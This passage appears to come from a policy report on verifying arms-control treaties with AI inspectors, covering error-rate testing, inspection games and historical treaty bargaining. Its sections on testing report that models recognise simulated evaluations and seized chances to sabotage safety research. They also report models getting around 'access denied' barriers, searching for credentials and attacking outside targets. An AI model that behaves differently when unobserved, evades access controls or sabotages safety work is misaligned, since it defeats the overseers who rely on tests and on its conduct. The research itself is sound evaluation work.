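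The obvious remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from real work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They logged sessions in which their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used an AI coding assistant, then had models do similar tasks in a simulated copy of that environment. When the models compared a real session with a simulated one, the best of them picked out the simulation only 62% of the time.

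Even 62% leaves room for a large difference in behaviour. Suppose an inspector misses a share *t* of staged violations and a share *m* of real ones. Someone who saw equal numbers of each could guess "real" whenever the inspector missed the violation and "staged" whenever it caught it. This guesser would be right about a share *m* of the real violations and 1 − *t* of the staged ones, for an overall accuracy of (1 + *m* − *t*)/2. If nobody can guess with an accuracy above *a*, then

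*m* − *t* ≤ 2*a* − 1

With *a* at 62%, the gap could be as large as 24 percentage points, so an inspector that missed 1% of staged violations might miss 25% of real ones. The possible gap would be larger still if a better judge exceeded 62%, which is only the best these models managed. To guarantee a gap below 5 points, the testers would have to keep the best possible accuracy below 52.5%. Governments also have too few confirmed violations to measure *a* for violations. They could measure it for compliant cases, but that would limit only the gap in false alarms.

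The models more easily recognised other simulated tasks, which gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the high stakes as the reason. A violation might similarly reveal to an arms-control inspector that it is being tested. If testers stage violations at 20 of 1,000 sites and 5 other sites are really cheating, an inspector that assumes every violation is staged will be right about 80% of the violations, however realistic the staging. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion need not invalidate a test if the model would be equally suspicious of the same tasks in real use. The measured error rate would then be accurate, but an inspector that dismissed violations as drills would still perform badly.

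Replaying old work, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks, makes tests more realistic because most of the material is real. When another model had to pick the real version from each pair, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Two governments could replay archived sensor data and add a violation to some of it.

They could also compare how the inspector behaves in tests and on routine cases. In the earlier 1,000-site example, an inspector whose alarms are right half the time should raise about nine. If it raises 30, either its false-positive rate is higher in the field or more sites have violations, and visits could show which. But if it raises four or five, it may be missing every violation, or there may be none to find. Routine cases are therefore a much better check on false alarms than on misses.

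### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also check a model's internal computations for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the numbers in those computations, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models examined. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

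Changing a model's internal numbers is a stronger test than reading them. Anthropic suppressed the signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This may mean that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests. Or the model may recognise misuse by suspecting that something is artificial, which it would also do in real use. An inspector would raise the same problem, because suppressing its ability to notice that a scene looks staged might also make it worse at catching a host who has staged one.

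Outsiders can't examine the internals of most commercial models, but two governments that build an inspector together could agree to give both sides full access. They might still disagree about what they found. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that existing treaties rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, such as the neutron readings that distinguished the SS-20 missile from the SS-25. Methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. A probe's result might therefore give both sides a reason to investigate, but one side could easily reject it as proof that the inspector was sound.

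### A narrower inspector

A narrow model avoids much of this trouble. The Chinese warhead network receives only detector counts, so it cannot read about its scorer or reason about who is watching. It could still learn an accidental clue from its training examples, or contain a hidden flaw like the code that altered radiation readings only on Sundays.

However, a narrow model can do only a narrow task. A model that detects whether an object contains enough uranium for a warhead cannot check whether the shipping records are consistent with the satellite images. The evidence still has to be combined, and if a general model does that, the tests of the narrow model do not cover the final verdict. For a first treaty, it would probably be better to use narrow models for the measurements and have people combine the evidence.

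### How long a test result lasts

New versions of a model can behave very differently from old ones. OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after METR's report on Sol. In a test of whether models respect barriers such as "access denied" messages, Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the replayed coding tasks, serious flags fell from 73 to 34, but Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. An update that improves an inspector overall could likewise make it worse at finding one kind of violation.

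Small changes outside the model can matter just as much. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 0.4% when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. The two governments would therefore have to freeze the inspector's instructions, threshold and sensor software along with the model. They could detect changes to these files with the same kind of hash function that seals a plan for a staged violation.

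Retesting after every monthly update, at 299 fakes per test, would require nearly 3,600 fresh fakes a year. An easier first check is to run the old and new versions on the same archived cases and count the verdicts that change, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If none change in 10,000 cases, the update probably affects fewer than 0.03% of such cases. But if the archive contains 50 undiscovered violations, the update could still change the verdict on up to 5.8% of violations.

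A perfect score on 299 independent staged violations supports only the claim that this version of the inspector, with these settings and sensors, misses fewer than 1% of violations of the kinds in the test pool when they are presented as they were in the test. If anyone changes the inspector, the score no longer supports that claim. Extending the claim to real inspections also requires assuming that real violations resemble the staged ones and that the inspector treats both alike.

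An inspector's test results need to expire even if nobody updates it, because sensors wear out, armies buy new equipment, and a state can learn from past alarms what to avoid. No published data show how quickly the error rates would change, so the two governments would have to choose the interval between tests by judgement. The OPCW's usual interval of a year would be a reasonable starting point for an inspector that nobody updates in between.

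## Can two sides that fear opposite errors accept the same error rate?

Two governments that have tested an AI inspector and agree on its error rates at every threshold still have to choose a threshold. A government that mainly fears being cheated will want a low one, and a government that mainly fears a false accusation will want a high one. The superpowers differed in roughly this way during the Cold War. A book on verification from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, quotes an American agency that called verification "the critical element" of arms control and a Soviet statement that warned against "carrying it to absurd lengths".

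### How costs set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a site is in violation, C_fn the cost of a miss and C_fp the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs *p* × C_fn on average, and reporting a violation costs (1 − *p*) × C_fp. Reporting is therefore the better choice when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) gives a fuller version of this rule, with a separate value for each combination of what one side does (cheat or comply) and how the other responds (accuse or stay silent). The loss from a miss is then how much worse it is to stay silent about a violation than to accuse the violator. A government that could do nothing about a violation anyway loses little by missing it.

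A government that rates a miss 20 times worse than a false alarm should report a violation whenever the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. One that rates a false alarm 4 times worse than a miss should report only when the probability is above 4/5, or 80%. The two can therefore reasonably disagree about a case at 30%. If each government's milder error counts as a loss of 1, the first expects a loss of 6 from staying silent and 0.7 from reporting, while the second expects 0.3 from staying silent and 2.8 from reporting.

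They may also disagree about the probability of a violation, because each starts from its own base rate. In the earlier example, 0.5% of the sites were cheating, and readings ten times as likely to come from a violation as from a compliant site gave a probability of just under 5%. A government that believes 5% are cheating would put the probability at about 34%. O'Neill points out that both sides can be rational, since a government's prior distrust may rest on real experience of its rival.

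Costs and prior beliefs combine into one number, the strength of evidence that a government needs before it accuses. With *b* for the base rate it believes in, the readings must be more likely to come from a violation than from a compliant site by a factor of at least

(C_fp / C_fn) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

If the government that fears misses also assumes a base rate of 5%, this factor is 0.95, so it would accuse even on readings that slightly favour innocence. If the government that fears false alarms assumes a base rate of 0.5%, the factor is 796.

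The two governments' disagreement matters less in practice when the inspector is more accurate. Suppose the suspicion scores of compliant sites form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of violations form a curve of the same shape with an average of 2. With the factor of 0.95, the inspector would catch 85% of violations and falsely accuse about one compliant site in six. With the factor of 796, it would catch 1% of violations and almost never make a false accusation. If the violations averaged 6 instead of 2, it would catch more than 99% of them with the factor of 0.95 and 97% with the factor of 796, so the two governments would get nearly the same verdicts despite wanting very different thresholds.

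### Why the conflict is only partial

A reciprocal treaty subjects both states to inspection, so neither can choose a threshold for its rival alone. If the inspector whose scores average 0 for compliant sites and 2 for violations reports every score above 1, it catches 84% of violations but also accuses 159 of every 1,000 compliant sites. A government that demands this threshold because it fears Chinese cheating, for example, will have to explain false alarms at the same rate at its own compliant sites. A very high threshold would reduce those alarms but let its rival cheat with little risk of being caught.

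This brings the two positions closer but doesn't make them identical. A state with many more sites than its rival suffers more false alarms. A state that intends to cheat may also say it fears false accusations when it really wants a weak inspector, and its rival can't easily tell whether the fear is sincere.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, which should worry the government that fears misses. Suppose a state gains *G* from cheating undetected and loses *L* whenever the inspector accuses it, rightly or wrongly. With a detection rate of *d* and a false-positive rate of *f*, a state that complies can expect −*fL*, because it is sometimes accused anyway. If it cheats, it can expect (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. Compliance pays at least as well when

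*d* ≥ (*G* + *fL*) / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, the inspector must catch 20% of violations if it never raises a false alarm, 24% if its false-positive rate is 5%, and 44% if that rate is 30%. The requirement rises because an innocent state that is often accused has less to lose by cheating.

Harsher penalties reduce the detection rate needed to make honesty the better choice, but never below the false-positive rate. The FT-34 inspectors with the least access caught 3% of the fakes and rejected 15% of the real weapons, so no penalty would have been harsh enough.

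In the formula, a false accusation harms a state as much as a true one. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) assumes that it does less harm, presumably because an innocent state can clear its name. If it does half as much harm, the detection rate needed to deter cheating at *f* = 30% falls from 44% to 32%. Giving innocent states a quick way to clear themselves therefore helps to deter cheating.

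The next table applies the formula to the same inspector, keeping *L* at 4.

| Inspector reports scores above | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Detection rate needed if *G* = 1 | Detection rate needed if *G* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 20% | 56% |

A threshold of 1 deters the rival whether it has a little or a lot to gain from cheating, and a threshold of 3 deters it in neither case. A threshold of 2 deters it only if it has little to gain, so the dispute is over that threshold. Two governments that argue about error rates may therefore be disagreeing about each other's motives.

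### The games inspectors play

Mathematicians have studied such conflicts since the 1960s using inspection games, models in which an inspector and the inspected party each choose the best response to the other. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal scheme as one that induces the inspected party to behave legally.

Avenhaus begins with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and inspectors check 5% of passengers, a fare dodger's expected fine equals the fare, so a passenger with no scruples doesn't care whether they buy a ticket. If each check costs €1.50 and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare, the fines just pay for the checks, so the transport company gains nothing by making more or fewer. At these two rates, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists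 call a Nash equilibrium.

If each check caught a dodger only half the time, inspectors would have to check 10% of passengers to make buying a ticket worthwhile. This helps explain one of the paradoxes in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989), that states will use better verification technology less often. If a rival rarely uses a good inspector, a government should not assume that the rival has stopped caring about cheating.

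Avenhaus then adds false alarms to an arms-control version. The inspecting side decides whether to run an inspector with fixed error rates, and the inspected side decides whether to cheat. If the inspected side never cheated, the inspector would produce nothing but false alarms, and the inspecting side would do better to switch it off. Cheating would then pay. Provided the inspector is accurate enough to deter when it is on, each side ends up choosing at random, and the inspected side cheats with a probability of

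1 / (1 + (C_fn / C_fp) × (*d* / *f*))

The costs in this formula are those of the inspecting side. If an inspector catches 62% of violations and has a 5% false-positive rate, and the government using it rates misses 20 times worse than false alarms, the government's rival would cheat 0.4% of the time. If the government instead rated false alarms 4 times worse than misses, the rival would cheat 24% of the time, because it would know how reluctant the government is to run the inspector at all. A government's fear of false alarms can therefore lead to more missed violations if its rival knows about that fear.

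The result changes if the inspecting side always inspects and announces its false-positive rate in advance, and its rival believes the announcement. The inspecting side can then choose a threshold just low enough to make cheating unprofitable, and in the model the rival complies. For the inspector in the table, with *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, this means catching about 20% of violations and accusing 0.23% of compliant sites. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter on such announcements, observes that both players want to avoid false alarms. When deterrence works, there are no violations to miss, so false alarms are the only errors and both governments want the highest threshold that still deters.

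A detection rate of 20% will not reassure a government that isn't sure deterrence works. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides states into those that always comply, those that always cheat and those that an inspector can deter. Among the thresholds that deter cheating, an optimist chooses the one with the fewest false alarms, while a pessimist chooses the one that catches the most violations, in case deterrence fails. The paper also considers a compromise threshold, which makes cheating as unattractive as possible compared with complying. For the inspector in the table, the compromise threshold catches 87% of violations and accuses 19% of compliant sites.

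Weissenberger sees good reason to stay away from the optimist's threshold, because a small mistake there can lead a deterred state to cheat. But an inspector that accuses almost everyone also makes cheating worthwhile, because in his model an accused cheat keeps some of its gains and so ends up better off than an accused innocent. He equates always accusing with having no treaty.

### Keeping a promise to accuse

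These arrangements depend on the inspecting side keeping its promise to accuse its rival when an alarm sounds. Once it believes that this threat has deterred cheating, it should conclude that every alarm is false and ignore it. Weissenberger assumes that it keeps the promise anyway. O'Neill doubts that a sensible government would keep a promise to accuse a rival it believes to be innocent unless something forced it to.

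An AI inspector could supply part of that force, though it can't make governments act on its reports. Two governments can fix its threshold before any evidence arrives, and it will keep reporting at that threshold whatever either of them later believes.

O'Neill's own game has no binding promises, and it leads to the surprising result in his title. He compares two tests that return only "guilty" or "innocent". The original test returns "guilty" for 30% of violations and 20% of compliant cases. The improved test returns "guilty" for 76% of violations and 10% of compliant cases, so it has lower rates of both errors.

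| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| How often the inspected side cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation after a "guilty" result | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation after an "innocent" result | 50% | 3% |

After a "guilty" result, the inspecting side is less sure of a violation with the better test, because that test deters most cheating and so a larger share of its alarms are false. O'Neill argues that Reagan administration officials had the wrong goal when they demanded verification that would produce little ambiguity. An AI inspector whose alarms are right only half the time may be a poor inspector, or a good one that has deterred most violations.

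In another of his examples, a better test raises cheating from 12.5% to 14.3% because it leads the inspecting side to accuse more cautiously. False alarms fall from 24% to 10%, and the detection rate hardly changes. Both sides prefer the better test despite the extra cheating, so the government that fears misses isn't always making a concession when it accepts a change that protects the innocent.

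### How far to trust the games

Avenhaus's Munich example is a rare check of a model against real behaviour. Inspectors checked roughly the model's recommended share of passengers. But the model also implied that fines would cover the cost of the checks, and the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and that the checks were not purely random. The model was off by a factor of two even though everyone knew the fare and the fine, so nobody should use a similar one to predict how often China or the United States would cheat. O'Neill says he did not build his model for numerical predictions.

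The games assume that both states know the detection rate, which is one of the more worrying assumptions for an AI inspector. In practice, the states would estimate the rate from staged violations, and a state that had secretly found a flaw in the inspector would know that its own chance of being caught was much lower. Suppose the official detection rate is 62%, but one state has a disguise that works nine times out of ten, so its chance of being caught is only 10%. With *G* = 1, *L* = 4 and a false-positive rate of 5%, deterrence needs a detection rate of 24%, so this state would not be deterred, and its rival would not know.

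The games also treat the loss *L* as given. If no government ever acts on the inspector's reports, *L* is zero and the formula requires a detection rate of 100%. Two governments might deter more cheating by agreeing on what happens after an alarm than by spending years raising the inspector's detection rate from 90% to 95%.

According to Avenhaus, arms-control officials have often objected to the assumption that a state might break an agreement it has ratified. He replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. His answer is fair and doesn't imply that most states cheat.

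### One threshold for questions, another for accusations

The simplest bargain is a single threshold between the ones the two governments want. Technical evidence can narrow the range but can't determine the number. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Moscow offered three, and that neither number came from a technical expert. He regards how much remaining risk a government will tolerate as a political judgment.

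An inspector's report can lead to a private question or a public accusation, and these also need different thresholds because a false question does much less damage. The government in the earlier example rates a false accusation 4 times worse than a miss. If it rates a false question only a tenth as bad as a false accusation, its threshold for questions is 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or about 29%. Both governments would then want to ask about the case at 30%, even though they disagree about whether to make an accusation.

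A two-stage system might work like this:

1. The AI inspector sends a confidential question to the inspected side whenever the suspicion score is above 1.
2. The inspected side explains, and inspectors visit the site or use a different kind of sensor.
3. The inspecting side makes an accusation only if the second check also points to a violation.

Suppose the second check catches 90% of the violations that reach it, has a false-positive rate of 2%, and errs independently of the first. The system catches 0.84 × 0.9, or 76%, of violations and accuses 0.16 × 0.02, or 0.3%, of compliant sites. To catch 76% with the suspicion score alone, the inspector would have to accuse nearly 10% of compliant sites. In a treaty covering 1,000 sites with 5 violations, the first stage would raise about 162 questions, and the second would reduce them to about seven accusations, four of them correct.

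O'Neill's example of such a second stage is drilling for radioactivity wherever a seismic network has reported a suspected nuclear test. If the drilling finds radioactive debris, a false alarm is very unlikely, though the combined system could still miss some tests.

The second stage can't recover violations that the first one missed, and the question warns a cheating state that someone is looking. That state may need only a week to move a launcher, while a tunnel is harder to remove, so the time allowed for a reply should depend on what the treaty limits. The questions also have to stay confidential. If either government leaks one, it becomes almost as damaging as an accusation, and the government that fears false alarms will want its high threshold back.

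The treaty could include further steps between raising a question and ending the treaty. For agreements limiting AI itself, Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspections or the loss of market access.

### Equal treatment

Two rivals might agree more easily if the inspector treated them equally, but there are several ways to do that. Using the same threshold in both countries may produce different error rates, as the Nevada formula did in Kazakhstan. Suppose violations score 2 on average in the United States but only 1.5 in China, because the developers had fewer Chinese examples. A threshold of 2 then gives a false-positive rate of 2.3% in both countries, but a detection rate of 50% in the United States and 31% in China.

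To catch half of the violations in China too, the governments would have to lower the threshold there to 1.5, which would raise China's false-positive rate to 6.7%. Unless they make the inspector more accurate in China, they can equalize the two states' false-positive rates or their detection rates, but not both.

Equalising the false-positive rates might be best, provided that both detection rates are high enough to deter. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, the detection rate needed is about 22%, which both countries would meet. Equal false-positive rates can still produce different numbers of false alarms. If one state has 1,000 compliant sites and the other has 200, a rate of 2.3% produces 23 false alarms for the first and about 5 for the second. The state with more sites may ask for a limit on the total number of false alarms instead.

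### Looking three times

Repeated inspections can reduce one error or both, depending on how the governments combine the results. The table assumes three independent inspections of the same object, each with the 38% miss rate and 5% false-positive rate measured with X-rays in FT-34.

| Rule for reporting a violation | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 38% | 5% |
| Any alarm in three looks | 5% | 14% |
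| At least two alarms in three looks | 32% | 0.7% |
| Three alarms in three looks | 76% | 0.01% |

The "any alarm" rule suits the government that fears misses, and requiring three alarms suits the one that fears false accusations. Requiring alarms in two out of three inspections reduces both errors compared with a single inspection, so both governments should prefer it, apart from the cost and the extra exposure of secrets.

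These figures hold only if the three looks are independent, as the 16 rounds in the Chinese warhead scheme must be. Suppose inspectors miss 38% of fakes because those fakes have a disguise that works every time, and they always catch the others. Three looks would still miss 38% under either rule. If the false alarms were random, the "any alarm" rule would raise their rate to 14%, while requiring two alarms would reduce it to 0.7%. If the false alarms also had a lasting cause, such as an old bunker that always looks suspicious, repeated looks would change neither error rate.

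Later looks therefore have to differ from the first. Inspectors could return in another season, approach from another side or use a sensor that measures something else.

Repeated inspections create another problem. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) notes that a single pair of overall error rates is enough only if the players don't care about timing. If an inspector checks a site every month and misses violations 38% of the time, it would catch a continuing violation in 1.6 checks on average, assuming each check is independent. But with a 5% false-positive rate, it would also accuse a compliant site once every 20 months on average, or produce 50 false alarms a month across 1,000 such sites.

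Extra inspections are not always worthwhile. Avenhaus considers a facility where a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any cheating, and asks whether less reliable inspections during the year would help. If the state would lose more from immediate detection than it could gain from a full year of cheating, it will comply without the extra inspections, which would then produce only false alarms.

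### When no bargain exists

An agreement needs a detection rate high enough to deter each state, and it must benefit each state more than the inspector harms it. Suppose each state has 1,000 compliant sites and values the treaty at 20 units a year, on the same scale as *G* and *L*. If each false accusation does 4 units of harm, a state can tolerate at most five a year, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the inspector with averages of 0 and 2 catches 28% of violations. That is enough to deter a state with *G* = 1, but deterring a state with *G* = 5 requires about 56%.

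A threshold low enough to deter the second state would produce about 34 false accusations a year, at a cost of nearly 140. No single threshold meets both conditions, so these two governments cannot reach a bargain, however reasonable they are.

The two-stage system could save the agreement. It catches 76% of violations and makes about three false accusations a year, which do 13 units of harm. The roughly 159 needless questions can then do no more than 7 units in total, so each must do a state little more than 1% of the harm of a false accusation. A discreet request for an explanation might meet that limit, but a visit to a missile base probably wouldn't.

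In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the trade-off between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control. If any level of access that would deter cheating is too dangerous to allow, the states will keep arming, even though both would be better off with a deal. They argue, for example, that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.

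Their model includes misses but not false alarms. Adding false alarms would probably make agreements even rarer, because deterrence would then require a higher detection rate and often more access.

Sometimes the gain from cheating is too large for verification to deter it. Daley warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A state that expects a lead in advanced AI to give it a lasting advantage has little reason to let a rival monitor its progress. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes that the gain would be so large, arguing that racing to build an AI far more capable than people could provoke a war or end with the winner losing control of the system. Both states would then prefer mutual restraint, and each would race only if it expected the other to. If this is right, *G* is small or negative, and a modest detection rate would deter cheating.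 But a government that doesn't believe in those dangers will still see a large gain.

The inspecting side judges a threshold by its own estimate of its rival's gain. Panda and McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that governments find it harder to dismiss worst cases as the stakes rise. A government that assumes its rival has *G* = 5 will reject the threshold of 2 in the earlier table, even if the true value is 1 and that threshold would have been enough.

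## How have treaties dealt with doubtful evidence?

Governments have often signed treaties despite disagreeing about thresholds. Their negotiators seldom set an error rate, and instead bargained over what should happen after a doubtful finding: how many visits one side could demand, who could stop a visit, and where officials could ask awkward questions in private. None of these arrangements involved AI.

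### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the American and British governments wanted any test ban to include inspections of unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

The United States first demanded one inspection for every five unidentified events, according to a letter from Arthur Dean, who had led the US delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks (*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, 1963). Soviet scientists had counted no more than 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists expected more events, and 100 would have meant 20 inspections. In November 1962 Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better instruments had reduced the US demand to between eight and ten inspections. By April 1963 the United States was asking for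 seven.

The Soviet offer of two or three inspections a year was not based on such a calculation. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought inspections were unnecessary and said he had offered them solely to reach an agreement, according to a note published with Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). He also worried that inspectors would spy on the way to the site. Kuznetsov refused to link the number of inspections to the number of tremors. When Dean asked for evidence that distant instruments could identify every test, Kuznetsov answered that this would only prolong the discussions.

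Daley's remark that neither number came from a technical expert therefore fits the Soviet figure better than the American one. But the ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events was itself a political choice, and it yields the American demand for seven inspections only if there were about 35 such events a year.

The two sides disagreed over whether to allow seven inspections or three, and a rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered. Suppose a state hid five tests among 60 unidentified tremors and inspectors chose which tremors to visit at random. Seven inspections would have a 47% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have a 23% chance. In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, which would raise both figures.

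Dean thought a quota of three inspections would mean one in practice. A government would always hold some back to avoid being left with none, he reasoned, and after using one it would face a great debate about whether to use the others. A quota covering several years would ease this problem. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea in a joint letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The offer was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from April 1963.

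The governments also disagreed about where inspectors could go. Khrushchev had implied that they should visit only earthquake regions. Kennedy replied that an unidentified tremor in a region with few earthquakes would be especially suspicious. In the terms used for an AI inspector, the base rate of innocent tremors there is low, so the same seismic signal is stronger evidence of a test.

The talks then stalled over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections and expected the rest to follow easily, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to agree on most of the procedures first. Khrushchev also seems to have believed that Dean had already offered two to four inspections, which Dean denied.

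The treaty that the three governments signed that August banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A compromise of five inspections might have saved a complete ban, but it would not have removed the doubt about hidden tests. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that Washington maintained a state could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. A right to inspect suspicious tremors would be little use if nobody detected the explosion.

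### The "whoops" provision

In 1974, the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 and that President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the figure after learning that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations could easily have monitored any of the three limits, so verification probably did not decide the choice.

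A state that means to obey a limit on the size of nuclear tests can still exceed it by accident, because weapons designers cannot predict a new bomb's yield exactly. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its 1976 companion on peaceful explosions therefore came with what officials called the "whoops" provision, which allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. Neither side would treat such a breach as a violation, but either could ask for consultations about it.

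The provision excused the tester's mistakes but did not address measurement errors by the monitor. It also left "slight" undefined, and seismometers cannot measure whether a breach was unintentional. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about ten Soviet tests that had measured above the limit by 1988. Even if all of them had actually exceeded it, that would be fewer than one a year. The number of breaches alone could not establish a violation, so the argument had to be about their size and whether the Soviets had intended them.

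Two governments could give an AI inspector a similar allowance and calculate how large it should be. Suppose a compliant state can expect three false alarms a year that it cannot immediately explain. If the alarms are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. With an allowance of six, the state would exceed the limit in only 3.4% of years, or about once every 30 years. But a state whose violations set off three further alarms a year would exceed it in only 39% of years. Because an allowance could hide some cheating, there is good reason to copy the other half of the 1974 arrangement too and let either side ask about every alarm.

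### Violations that matter

Other officials tried to define which violations a treaty's monitors must catch. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes the best-known definition, from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze. Nitze said that if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side any benefit.

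By this standard, an inspector can miss small violations as long as it catches a large one early enough. Suppose an inspector has a chance *d* of noticing a secret build-up each month. The build-up becomes dangerous after *T* months, and a response takes *R* months to prepare. If each month's check is independent, then

chance of detection in time = 1 − (1 − *d*)^(*T* − *R*)

If *d* is 20% and a build-up takes a year, the inspector has a 93% chance of detecting it before it is complete. If the response takes six months, the inspector has to detect the build-up in the first six months, and the chance of that is 74%. That chance could be much lower if the same disguise works every month.

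The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned in much this way about the 150-kiloton limit. American estimates of Soviet yields could be wrong by a factor of two, but officials considered this acceptable because they thought they would notice sustained testing above the limit, and that a single test that escaped accurate measurement would gain the Soviet Union little. In the 1980s, Defense Department witnesses cited the same factor of two but concluded that it was unacceptable. They argued that most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so illegal tests of 300 to 450 kilotons had become militarily significant.

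Nitze's standard also sets no limit on false alarms, and it is harder to meet when cheating brings a quick advantage. Daley points out that monitors get no warning if they detect a forbidden AI training run only after someone has finished and copied the model.

### Where inspectors do state their error rates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, is the main exception to this bargaining. Panda and McKeon describe its central task as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities", which is close to Nitze's standard but with numerical thresholds. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for one bomb, and the agency aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month.

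At a plant that handles loose material, inspectors calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is almost never exactly zero, because scales and chemical samples are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. The agency's usual practice is to set the alarm level so that an honest plant has at most a 5% chance of triggering it. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ, that level is 1.645σ. A loss must be another 1.645σ larger to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, so

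smallest loss that the inspectors can expect to detect = 3.29σ

An error rate can be known in advance and still be high. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA's standard figure for σ is 1% of the plutonium handled. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms a year, σ is 80 kilograms, and the smallest loss a yearly balance can be expected to reveal is about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Someone who took one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. The agency therefore also relies on seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

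It does better with material in sealed containers, which inspectors can count and sample. To find the number of containers they should check, they use

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

where *N* is the number of containers, *D* is how many a thief would have to empty, and β is the acceptable chance of a miss. If a store has 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a thief must empty four to get 8 kilograms. Checking 44 cans at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

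The IAEA can calculate these numbers because it measures mass. Its inspectors can weigh objects of known mass to measure their errors, and the plant's owner has declared how much material there should be. An AI inspector that counts containers could use the same sampling formula, but one that judges whether a convoy looks suspicious has no equivalent of a known mass for measuring its errors.

The numbers also apply only to declared material. Nobody can give a comparable detection probability for a secret plant. An IAEA alarm leads first to an investigation, and the agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its obligations. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, mainly because Iran had not credibly explained uranium traces at undeclared sites.

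### Who can stop an inspection?

A voting rule can also favour one kind of error over the other. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another member at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour.

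| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the inspection | Hurts the inspection |
| Time for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Known inspections of this kind | None | None (treaty not in force) |

An evenly split council would allow a chemical inspection but block a nuclear one. The chemical rule therefore suits a government that fears missing a violation, while the nuclear rule suits one that fears needless intrusion. As in 1963, negotiators bargained over the number in the nuclear rule. China wanted inspections to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, while others had been ready to accept a simple majority of 26.

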